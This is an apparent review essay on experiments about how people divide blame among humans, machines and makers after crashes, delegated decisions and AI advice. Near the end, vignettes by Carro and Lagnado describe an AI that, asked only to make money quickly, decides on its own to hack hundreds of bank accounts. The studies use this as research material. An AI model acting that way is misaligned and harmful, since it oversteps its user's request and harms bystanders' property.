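In one experiment, 786 participants judged cases in which one driver intervened by wrongly swerving. They gave that driver average blame scores of 81 to 87, and the driver who had stayed on course 16 to 22. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

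### When both drivers make a mistake

The result was different for missed interventions. In a second experiment, the machine failed to swerve in every case, but participants blamed it less when a human had also made a mistake. It received 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone, 59.5 when it had a human as its secondary driver, and 48.5 when it was the secondary driver to a human.

The human's rating did not rise to make up for the machine's lower one. A human who drove alone received 75.7 points, compared with 72.8 as the primary driver alongside a machine and 70.2 as the secondary driver. The other experiment, with 786 participants, allows a stricter comparison because it also included cars with two human drivers or two software programs. A human primary driver received 73.5 points with a human partner and 77.7 with a machine. A human secondary driver received 74.0 points with a human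 partner and 72.7 with a machine. Having a machine instead of a human as a partner therefore raised the primary driver's rating by only about 4 points and lowered the secondary driver's by about 1.

So responsibility hardly shifted in the strict sense, but the gap between human and machine was wide, averaging about 17 points in both experiments. Participants had rated the two as equally competent, so the gap doesn't seem to come from lower expectations of the machine.

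The gap was much smaller among the general public. Awad and colleagues rewrote the missed interventions as realistic news articles and showed them to 375 workers on Mechanical Turk, who blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine. When a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same articles, the gap was 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues count this as a replication, and 33 of 40 demographic groups did blame the human more. But the gap was three quarters smaller, so the paid online workers in the earlier experiments may have been unusually lenient towards machines.

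The researchers worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly when a driver has also made a mistake. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that, and the Miami jury was not lenient towards Tesla.

### The same cars in a trolley dilemma

One of the team's experiments replaced the avoidable death with a trolley dilemma. Five men are walking in the car's lane and one man is in the other lane. In the missed-intervention case, both drivers keep the car on course and it kills the five.

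In 2018 the researchers reported that the difference between human and machine had disappeared, with a non-significant gap of 2.3 points, compared with 17.3 and 13.3 in the experiments with an avoidable death. They warned that findings about mistakes might not apply to dilemmas. The 2020 paper reports a significant difference of 3.6 points (p < .001), compared with 16.9 and 17.5, and replaces the warning with a statement that the findings may still hold in dilemmas.

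Most of this change comes from the analysis. The 2.3-point difference compares only primary drivers. Among secondary drivers, the human received 5.1 points more than the machine, and the average of the two differences is 3.7. The published analysis averages over the two roles and leaves out participants who rated the car's programmer. The 2018 paper also used an unusually strict significance threshold of 1%. The 2.3-point difference has a standard error of 0.96 and a p-value of about .015, so it would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

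People blame the human slightly more in the dilemma, but sharing control explains almost none of that difference, as the 2018 paper's average ratings after a missed intervention show. In those ratings, "machine" covers both the car and its maker.

| | Human drives alone | Human primary, machine secondary | Machine primary, human secondary | Machine drives alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable death: human | 75.7 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 32.6 |
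| Avoidable death: machine | 36.3 | 48.5 | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| Dilemma: human | 38.1 | 39.1 | 41.6 | 19.1 |
| Dilemma: machine | 30.7 | 36.5 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

In the dilemma, a human driving alone received 2.6 points more blame than a machine driving alone. When they shared control, the gap was 3.7 points, an increase of about 1 point, compared with about 17 for the avoidable death. The machine's blame rating in the dilemma did not fall when it had a human partner. The 2018 paper's report of no difference between human and machine was therefore wrong, but its conclusion that the main finding doesn't carry over to dilemmas was right.

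The table also shows that when a machine replaced a human driver, the rating for the car and its maker rose by 39 points in the avoidable crash but by only 5 in the dilemma. In the dilemma, the rating for the human in the car fell by 19. These ratings combine cause with blame and the car with its maker, so we can't tell from them exactly what participants thought of the manufacturer. Still, they suggest that blame for companies may rise much less in trolley cases than it does after ordinary crashes.

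Dilemmas may be so different because people make allowances for a machine's mistakes but may not see a mistake in a dilemma. Awad and colleagues point out that staying on course isn't obviously a mistake if the alternative is to kill a man who was not in danger. They also note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibits trading one victim against another.

That can't be the whole explanation, because blame ratings were also low when a driver made an obvious mistake. Drivers who swerved away from one man and killed five were rated 32 to 40, while drivers who swerved into one man when nobody had to die were rated 78 to 85. Participants seem to have blamed drivers much less for any choice, even a terrible one, when a death was inevitable.

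Malle and Scheutz reported that people are lenient towards a human who does nothing in a dilemma but not towards a robot. This asymmetry is another possible explanation, though one result counts against it. Both drivers do nothing in a missed intervention, so leniency towards the human could cancel out leniency towards the machine. But then a human driving alone should have received less blame than a machine driving alone, and the human received slightly more.

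The comparison is also limited because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to read about a dilemma or an avoidable death. They ran the dilemma experiment in November 2016 and the other two in May and September 2017, with different participants. Because the gap between human and machine varied so much between online workers and the general public, differences in who took part could also explain some of the difference between experiments.

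### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can protect machines in a similar way. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when a complex automated system malfunctions, and this protects the system.

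One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery recounts how a faulty device, which the airline was already replacing on other aircraft, caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots then made a series of fatal errors. According to Elish, the public and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the mechanical fault as an afterthought.

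Avery finds the idea compelling but calls the evidence anecdotal. A manufacturer has an obvious motive to blame a pilot, but it is less clear why a juror with no stake in the matter would do so.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tests whether uninvolved people blame an operator who could hardly have prevented the accident. Participants, all licensed drivers, read about a driver named Robyn. Her car has been driving itself for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and signals her to take over at once. She fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, she had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

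Participants understood that the driver, Robyn, would be less aware of the road and less able to take control if she was distracted, but they still blamed her more when she was. They blamed her about equally whether she had chosen to read the news or her mind had wandered. They did not blame the car or the manufacturer more when they thought she was less able to react. On a 100-point scale, the researchers' statistical model estimated that the car received about 65 points less blame than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

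In their written explanations, many participants said that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car when she bought or used it, and should have known that it might fail. Research on human attention suggests that people can't supervise a car for hours without their attention drifting, which weakens this view, but participants weren't told about that research. Most also had little experience with such cars; 201 of the 250 people recruited said they never or rarely drove one.

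The experiment supports the idea that people blame operators more than the operators' abilities justify. It doesn't show that automation is the reason, because it had no version in which a human driver, such as an instructor in a car with dual controls, suddenly handed over to Robyn. People might expect just as much of her in that case.

People who oversee a machine themselves seem to make more allowance for their lack of control, at least when they can see it. In Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), *Don't blame me*, 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how morally responsible they were on a seven-point scale.

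Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about what was happening. Having two options instead of six made no reliable difference. Ratings of the developer did not change with the number of options. For the AI, Faas and colleagues report no change in their summary but a significant difference between the groups with one and six options in their analysis.

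Greyed-out buttons make it obvious that a person has no choice, whereas Robyn's wandering mind looks like her own failing. That may explain why a loss of control reduced responsibility for the drone's overseers but not for her. Participants may also have been kinder to themselves than observers would have been. Either way, the result implies that a company could keep its overseers feeling responsible by leaving them a second option, even a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" but did not test them, because their AI removed only unsuitable actions.

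### Handing a decision to a human

Avery tested the crumple zone more directly by varying who hands control to the human, though not in the first experiment. In that one, 30 participants read 16 reports of accidents in which an AI had told the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average was also 12.5 when the scale named the AI's developers instead of the AI, and 15.4 when it named the company that created it, so participants weren't sparing the AI just because it was a machine.

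The accident reports varied how long the driver had been in control, how difficult the situation was and how often the AI handed over control. Drivers got most of the fault in every version, even when the crash came soon after the handover rather than half an hour later.

The second experiment, with 130 participants, was about a judge who sets bail. An expert adviser, either an AI or a human, recommends $40,000 for a young Black man when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge follows the recommendation and the man, unable to pay, spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Auditors later suspect racial bias. On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), the average rating was 46.8 for the human adviser and 37.6 for the AI, about 9 points closer to the judge.

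In a follow-up with 80 participants, some also read about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands control to them. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for those who weren't told. So part of the extra fault may come from not knowing how hard handovers are. But the text stated that handovers set people up to fail, so participants may have guessed what answer the researcher wanted.

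In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase when a human and an AI work side by side. In four experiments with 1,801 participants in total, a bank employee assesses loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members.

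The employee's share was 7 to 13 points higher when the partner was an AI. (The paper's summary table gives 14 for one comparison, but the accompanying analysis is consistent with 13.) The increase was about the same for serious and minor mistakes. It also occurred when participants imagined being the employee, although they assigned themselves about 9 points less responsibility than they assigned an employee called Jo. The researchers attribute the effect partly to participants seeing the AI as less free to make its own choices.

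An average increase of 13 points could mean that most people blamed the human a little more, or that a minority blamed the human for everything. The spread of the answers fits the second possibility well. In the experiment where the team had falsified clients' finances, the employee's average share was 51.4 with a human colleague and 64.6 with an AI, while the standard deviation rose from 10.8 to 22.7. If 27% of participants had moved the slider all the way to the employee because they refuse to hold a machine responsible, and the rest had answered as they would for two humans, the average would be 64.6 and the standard deviation about 23.5. A similar share refused to blame the machine in Malle and Scheutz's experiments. That doesn't prove that the bank participants thought the same way, but such a refusal would explain the effect without any general tendency to think worse of people who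 work with AI.

### Do these results contradict each other?

Avery's bail experiment and the bank experiments suggest that a machine partner increases blame for the human. In the two-driver experiments, it mainly reduced blame for the machine. These findings are compatible because a slider divides a fixed total of blame, so the human's share goes up whenever the machine's blame goes down.

The ratings from the two-driver car can be converted into shares to show what a slider might have recorded.

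| Human's role | Partner | Human's rating | Partner's rating | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary driver | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 | 50% |
| Primary driver | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 | 59% |
| Secondary driver | Human | 74.0 | 73.5 | 50% |
| Secondary driver | Machine | 72.7 | 57.2 | 56% |

The human's share of the blame rises by 6 to 9 percentage points, close to the increases in the bail and bank experiments, even though the human secondary driver's blame rating fell slightly. The judge and the bank employee may likewise have received no more blame than they would have with a human partner, but we would need separate ratings to find out.

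This also suggests that the image of the crumple zone needs correcting. In the two-driver car, the machine received considerably less blame, but that blame did not shift to the human. The distinction matters less in court, where a jury has to divide the fault and the human may pay for any share not assigned to the machine.

Meier and colleagues seem to disagree more fundamentally. In their three studies of driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants, blame depended on who broke a norm, not on whether they were human or machine. That agrees with the results for bad interventions, where only one driver is at fault, and with *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In one of that paper's experiments, a human tells an AI to make money, or an AI tells a human to, and the recipient independently decides to hack bank accounts. Participants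 blamed whichever of them did the hacking.

The bank experiments don't conflict with this either, because participants didn't know who had broken the norm. Robyn's case also fits if participants thought the car had done its job by asking for help and she had failed to do hers.

Missed interventions are harder to explain, because the machine gets less blame even though both drivers break the same norm. Meier and colleagues described agents who acted independently, whereas the secondary driver in the two-driver car is there to correct the primary one. The machine also received less blame when it was supervising the human, so the main reason can't be that people regard a human supervisor as the one in charge, though that may contribute.

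The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. If the true gap is close to the 2.6 points found in the representative sample, three studies with 628 participants in total could easily have missed it.

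## Do people escape blame by letting a machine decide?

People who hand an unfair decision to another person escape most of the punishment for it. Handing it to a machine may also protect them, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it protects them as much. People are still more willing to delegate a moral choice to an AI than to a stranger, and the reason they give most often is that the AI will decide better.

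### Delegating an unfair choice to another person

In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), students in Zurich played in groups of four, each group dividing 20 points worth three Swiss francs apiece. The first player could choose a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave the first and second players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who then had to make it. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. These two stated what they would take in every possible situation before they learned what had happened.

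In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, not to the second player. The die had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. The table shows the average number of points players took away when the division was unfair.

| How the unfair division came about | Taken from first player | Taken from second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player chose it instead of delegating to a person | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
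| Second player chose it after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| First player chose it instead of delegating to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| The die chose it after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Delegating to a person cut the first player's punishment by 69%, and the second player received about as much punishment as the first avoided. Delegating to the die cut the first player's punishment by only 36%, and most of what they avoided was not shifted to anyone else, because nobody can take money from a die.

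Many first players seem to have delegated for this reason. Only 17% left the choice to the second player when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable option, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people hold a player responsible according to how much the player's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In the version with a human delegate, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair division. Delegating raised its probability from 39% to 40%, the rate at which second players chose it, and the second player's choice then made it certain. By this measure the first player caused only about 2% of the increase (1.1 of 61.1 percentage points), but 25% of the points the punishers took from the two players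 came from the first. The punishers may have had different expectations about how others would behave, or they may have resented the first player for not choosing the fair division.

The measure gives no responsibility to chance, so a player who raised the probability of the unfair division by using the die should be fully responsible for it. But the die provided some protection, even though it had no intentions and nobody could punish it.

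### Does a machine protect the delegator as well as a person does?

A die doesn't calculate anything, so it is a poor stand-in for the algorithms companies use to make decisions. When the airline AirBerlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's cartel office replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". A first version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) used this example to introduce an experiment on whether people can avoid blame this way.

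In an experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 participants at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The computer picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and the other participant received a bonus if the chosen answer to it was correct. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, and showed participants how well their potential delegate performed.

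Participants could raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to 40 units, or €4. Like the players in Zurich, they decided in advance for every case. The average changes were all positive, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward.

| | Own answers | Delegate's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, human delegate | 7.29 | 8.26 | +0.97 |
| Failure, machine delegate | 8.53 | 12.96 | +4.43 |
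| Success, human delegate | 20.28 | 20.94 | +0.66 |
| Success, machine delegate | 23.78 | 27.00 | +3.22 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than people who had relied on their own answers (p = .041). Delegating to a human made no reliable difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a human.

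That conclusion requires comparing the machine with the human delegate, and the researchers report tests only within each group. Their figures imply that the advantage of delegating was 3.46 units larger with the machine (p ≈ .20), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage was nearly as large after a success as after a failure, so participants may have thought using the algorithm was sensible whatever the result, rather than excusing people who had used it.

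The experiment is also very different from dodging blame for a selfish act. The delegator gained nothing from the other person's loss, and someone who is bad at puzzles has a good reason to delegate them. Participants delegated more often when they thought they had made more mistakes. They delegated to the machine in 56% of cases and to a human in 46%, which is not a reliable difference either.

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl that found the opposite. Participants could delegate a decision affecting someone else to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had played the same game. Only 27% chose the algorithm. Impartial observers gave larger rewards to those who chose the person, regardless of the outcome. People who delegate to a machine can therefore lose approval, at least where observers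 think a person should have decided.

Accepting a machine's advice may have a similar effect to delegating, although the human still makes the final choice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants pay to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished less when an adviser had encouraged the selfishness than when there had been no advice, and more when the adviser had urged generosity. Punishment did not depend on whether the adviser was a human or an AI, yet participants considered the selfish person more responsible when the advice came from an AI. Responsibility ratings alone would therefore have suggested that an AI adviser is a worse excuse than a human one.

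### A donation choice modelled on the trolley problem

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied whether people want to delegate, using a real choice structured partly like a trolley case. If participants did nothing for 20 seconds, the researchers would donate $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could instead act to send $7 to a charity to give vitamin A to seven children. Both programmes reduce young children's risk of dying. The researchers carried out the decision for one participant in ten.

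Before choosing, participants could delegate. Some could leave the decision to an AI, and others to a randomly selected participant. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money. The participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. (It was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves.)

In the first experiment, with 800 participants, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a human. The researchers also varied whether participants chose which donation to make or which of two donation vouchers to destroy. They expected destroying a voucher to feel worse and lead to more delegation, especially to the AI. Delegation to the AI was 18% when participants chose a donation and 16% when they chose a voucher to destroy. Delegation to a human was 5% and 9%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

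The second experiment used representative samples from Germany and the United States, with more than 4,800 people in total, half of whom only imagined making the choice. Overall, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a human, but these rates differed considerably depending on whether the stakes were real.

| | Delegated to AI | Delegated to human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined donation | 25.9% | 20.7% | 5.2 points |
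| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% | 13.8 points |

Participants delegated to the AI more often, and to a human less often, when the donation was real than when it was imagined. A study that used only imagined donations would have found less than half of the true gap between delegation to the AI and delegation to a human, which is a reason for caution about vignette experiments.

Hüholt and Szech suggest that people delegate to an AI to avoid responsibility, and persuade themselves that the AI is good at moral decisions so that they feel comfortable delegating. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability at 2.81 on a five-point scale when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Those who could delegate to a human rated AI at 2.47 on average in both cases. The increase from 2.63 to 2.81 is small but fits this explanation. Participants might also have assumed that researchers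 wouldn't let an incompetent AI distribute real money.

Participants' written reasons in the first experiment give less support to this explanation. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a human, 1 expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. About 400 people had each option, so roughly 3% of each group said they delegated to escape responsibility. The extra delegation to the AI came mainly from people who said they trusted it to choose well. These people may have been deceiving themselves, as the researchers suspect, but their answers can't show that.

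### Do people feel less responsible or guilty?

Escaping other people's punishment is different from feeling less responsible. In their second experiment, Hüholt and Szech asked participants how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and whether they had a moral obligation to make the decision. The combined ratings, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

| | Kept the decision | Delegated it | Difference |
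|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate available | 3.97 | 3.21 | −0.76 |
| AI delegate available | 4.13 | 3.13 | −1.00 |

People who delegated the decision felt less responsible than those who kept it, and the researchers emphasise that this gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. Most of the difference arose because people who kept the decision felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI. Those who delegated felt nearly the same whether they had handed the decision to an AI or a human. It is unclear whether delegating made people feel less responsible, or whether people who felt less responsible were more likely to delegate.

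The researchers randomly assigned people the option of delegating to an AI or to a human, so comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this problem. The ratings in the table, weighted by how many people delegated, average about 3.85 for people offered an AI and 3.83 for people offered a human. Offering an AI instead of a human therefore increased delegation without making people feel less responsible on average.

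Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) also found little difference between sharing a decision with a machine and sharing it with a human. Their 399 participants, mostly students in Jena, played for real money. In the shared versions, if both deciders chose the selfish option, they received 6 units each and a third person received 1. If either chose the fair option, all three received 5. In one version, a computer made the second decider's choice, selecting the selfish option as often as people had in an earlier session, but the second decider still received the money.

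People felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a 100-point scale, when they shared the decision with a human than when they decided alone. They felt about 2 points less responsible when they shared it with a computer than with a human, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 9 points less to 4 points more). Guilt differed by only 1 point, but the interval ran from 10 points less to 12 points more, so a moderate difference remains possible.

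One clear difference was that deciders felt 19 points more responsible for the second decider's pay when the computer was choosing. That makes sense, because the second decider had no say in the result and depended on the first. It doesn't mean that deciders shared less responsibility with the computer than with another human for what happened to the third person.

What people ask a machine to do may reveal more about their conscience than how guilty they say they feel. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants one to six cents for each die roll, according to the number they reported. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reports to a machine, honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

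- about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number
- about 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the machine
- about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

The researchers argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. The last figure may exaggerate how many people intended to cheat, because any setting short of maximum accuracy counted as at least partly dishonest. The dial also had no human equivalent. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to both human and machine agents, there was no clear evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more often than the humans. So being able to give vague instructions may ease a person's conscience more than delegating to a machine does.

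### Do people excuse themselves more than others?

Except for the imagined donations, the experiments on delegation, advice and cheating involved real money, but the sums were small and nobody was in physical danger. The evidence on crashes comes from imagined cases.

In Gill (2020), *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car*, participants faced a choice between hitting a pedestrian and being harmed themselves. According to Research Outreach's *Uncomfortable ethics for autonomous vehicles* (2022), a summary that Gill approved, participants either imagined driving an ordinary car and said what they would do, or imagined riding in a self-driving car and said what it should do. The car could stay on course and hit the pedestrian, or swerve into a tree or pole.

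Most participants chose to swerve in both cases, but the odds of choosing to hit the pedestrian were nearly twice as high in the self-driving car. If 20% of drivers would have hit the pedestrian, for example, doubling the odds would raise the figure to 33%. Across five studies, participants considered harm to the pedestrian more permissible when the self-driving car decided. Gill attributes this to participants holding the car responsible. The result was similar when participants put their arms in freezing water, which made the idea of harm more physical, but the crash was still imaginary.

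The effect was weaker when the potential victims were five pedestrians or a child. Having a machine to blame seems to make people more willing to protect themselves, but less so when the harm to others is especially serious. The usual trolley case puts five people in danger, so the effect may be small there.

Novak (2020), in *A Generalized Framework for Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that most earlier research asked people to judge such dilemmas as outsiders. Putting participants in the car helps show how they might excuse harm that benefits them. But participants in the self-driving car were also passengers, and passengers might feel less responsible even when a human is driving. Participants also judged what the car should do, not whether they deserved blame afterwards.

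Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, compared more directly how people judge themselves and others, using three vignette studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner selected an "Assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, or a lot of praise), participants gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0.

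Participants also rated the car's ability to sense and act at 3.9 out of 7 when they owned it and 3.5 when Alex did. Dong and Bocian treat these ratings as a substitute for asking how responsible the car was, and conclude that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for those of others. This conclusion is too strong, because participants attributed a fair amount of agency to Alex's car too. They also judged themselves slightly more favourably than Alex when the car avoided an accident, so part of the difference may be ordinary self-flattery.

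The second study gives better evidence because it varied whether the AI provided an excuse. Participants imagined that they or another person kept $8 of $10 and gave a partner $2, after an AI adviser called Delphi described this split as either ethical or unethical.

| Delphi's verdict on the split | Rating of self | Rating of other person |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

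An AI's advice can make people more or less critical of themselves. Participants were about 9 points more lenient towards themselves when Delphi had approved of the selfish split, but about 5 points harsher when it had not. In the third study, people were also more lenient towards a selfish person of their own gender than towards one of the other gender when Delphi had approved of the split, but not when there was no AI.

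None of the three studies included a human adviser. People might use a friend's approval in the same way, and Dong and Bocian recommend comparing the two in future research. The bank employees in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments had no such approval to cite, and participants who imagined being one of these employees accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a human.

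## Why does responsibility move when the decider is a machine?

People probably blame makers more because makers have already made some of the choices that a human driver would make on the spot. They blame users less when a machine takes over the users' choices, but still seem to credit users with more control than they have. The small increase in blame for victims may come mostly from guesses about what happened. Some people may also blame victims because they want to believe that the world is just, but that motive would also apply when a human decides.

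### The path model of blame

Research on blaming machines draws mainly on two models of how people blame each other. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, proposed the path model, in which an observer works through a series of questions:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did an agent (a person or a group) cause it?
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
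4. If so, did the agent's reasons justify it?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have prevented it (capacity)?

The order matters because each answer determines the observer's next question. An observer who finds no agent behind a death may be angry or sad, but has nobody to blame. If an agent acted intentionally, observers assign little blame when the act was justified and the most blame when it wasn't. If the agent caused harm by accident, observers blame them only for harm they should and could have prevented.

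Malle and colleagues argue that people mostly keep to these questions because blame can do damage, so others expect the blamer to justify it. People can call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but they can't so easily insist that someone deserves blame without giving a reason.

Suppose a driverless train loses its brakes while heading for five track workers. Its software follows a rule to save the larger number, so it turns the train onto a siding, where it kills one worker. The company that built the train wrote the rule. A controller at the railway started the train that morning and can watch it on a screen, but can't stop or steer it. An observer who followed the path model might judge the company and the controller as follows.

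| | Caused the death? | Intentionally? | What the blame depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (machine) | Yes, by taking the siding | Yes, if a machine can intend anything | Whether saving five justifies killing one |
| Company (maker) | Yes, by writing the rule and perhaps by fitting poor brakes | It intended the rule, but not this particular death | Whether the rule was justified, and whether the company should and could have prevented the brake failure |
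| Controller (user) | Slightly, by starting the train | No | Whether the controller should and could have stopped the train |
| Worker (victim) | Slightly, by being on the siding | No | Whether the worker should have stayed off the siding, and could have |

If a human driver had chosen the siding, the company would still be responsible for the brakes but not for the choice of track. So on the path model, replacing the driver with a machine should increase blame for the maker. Blame for the victim should stay the same unless observers imagine different facts, because the worker's position hasn't changed. A user who used to drive should receive less blame, because someone who can't steer is less able to prevent the death. The model predicts these shifts without assuming any bias against machines or companies.

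An observer who doesn't regard a train as an agent will also skip the first row and look for a person when answering the second question. This would explain why some people who refuse to blame a robot blame its programmers instead.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the path model in their experiment with mock jurors. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether the victim, the user and the company had each caused the harm, been obliged to prevent it and been able to prevent it. Among pairs of parties who had caused harm unintentionally, participants assigned at least as much fault to the party who met more of these conditions in 84% of cases. Randomly reshuffling the shares of fault would have produced that result in 58% of cases.

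The model was much worse at predicting how much blame each party received. Two parties who met exactly the same conditions received shares within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% after reshuffling. Yes-or-no answers about the conditions may be too crude, since one party's obligation can be much stronger than another's. Something outside the model could also influence how much blame people assign.

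### The culpable control model

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that the other influence is often the observer's own reaction. He distinguished three kinds of control:

- volitional behaviour control: whether the person freely chose the action
- causal control: how much the action contributed to the harm
- volitional outcome control: whether the person wanted and foresaw the result

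Alicke's account is similar to the path model, but he thinks people react emotionally to an event and those involved in it, and that a negative reaction makes them want to blame someone. They then exaggerate that person's control, accept weaker evidence of it, or look for facts that support the blame. He calls this blame validation.

In one of his experiments, a driver has an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. The road is slippery and something is blocking a stop sign. Participants considered his speeding a more important cause of the accident, relative to the road conditions, when he was hiding cocaine than when he was hiding an anniversary present, even though what he was hiding had no effect on how the car handled.

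In another case, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for a burglar. Participants thought the two beers the homeowner had drunk played a greater part in the shooting when the man turned out to be his daughter's boyfriend than when he turned out to be a violent criminal. These causal ratings didn't explain how much participants blamed the homeowner. Alicke concludes that people blamed him first and adjusted their judgments of the causes to match.

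Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and bias can affect the answers to their questions, so the disagreement is largely about how often this happens. In a reply to them, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman suggests that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other, with people repeatedly revising both.

Blame validation could explain why people blame a user who had little control, and it could also raise blame for a company that people already dislike. But both models can explain many of the same results, because an experiment that finds more blame alongside more perceived control can't show whether the blame or the perception came first. *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that participants expected more foresight from users of driverless cars than from taxi passengers, but this expectation could also have come before or after the blame.

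### Does it matter how freely the machine chose?

People may blame a human more because they see the machine as lacking autonomy. If so, we would expect them to put most of the blame on the person who gave the orders when a machine only follows them, and to blame the machine more when it makes its own choices. Alternatively, people may mainly blame whoever acted last, closest to the harm, whether human or machine.

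*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, compares these explanations in five experiments with about 690 British and American participants. In each story, a human or an AI hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings from the second, third and fourth experiments.

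| | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| AI decides to get money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | – |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 87.1 | 57.3 | – |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | – |
| Human orders the hack, developer added | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
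| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer added | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

In the first experiment's only version, a user called Henry asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack a bank. Participants gave the AI 78.4 points of blame and Henry 45. The AI had both made the criminal choice and acted last, so either explanation could account for the result.

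In the second experiment, Henry received nearly twice as much blame as the AI when he told it to break into the bank, although the AI still acted last. In earlier research on one human instructing another, participants generally saw the person who carried out the instruction as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado, who cite this research, suggest that autonomy explains the difference, because a human can refuse an order, while people may regard an AI as more like a tool.

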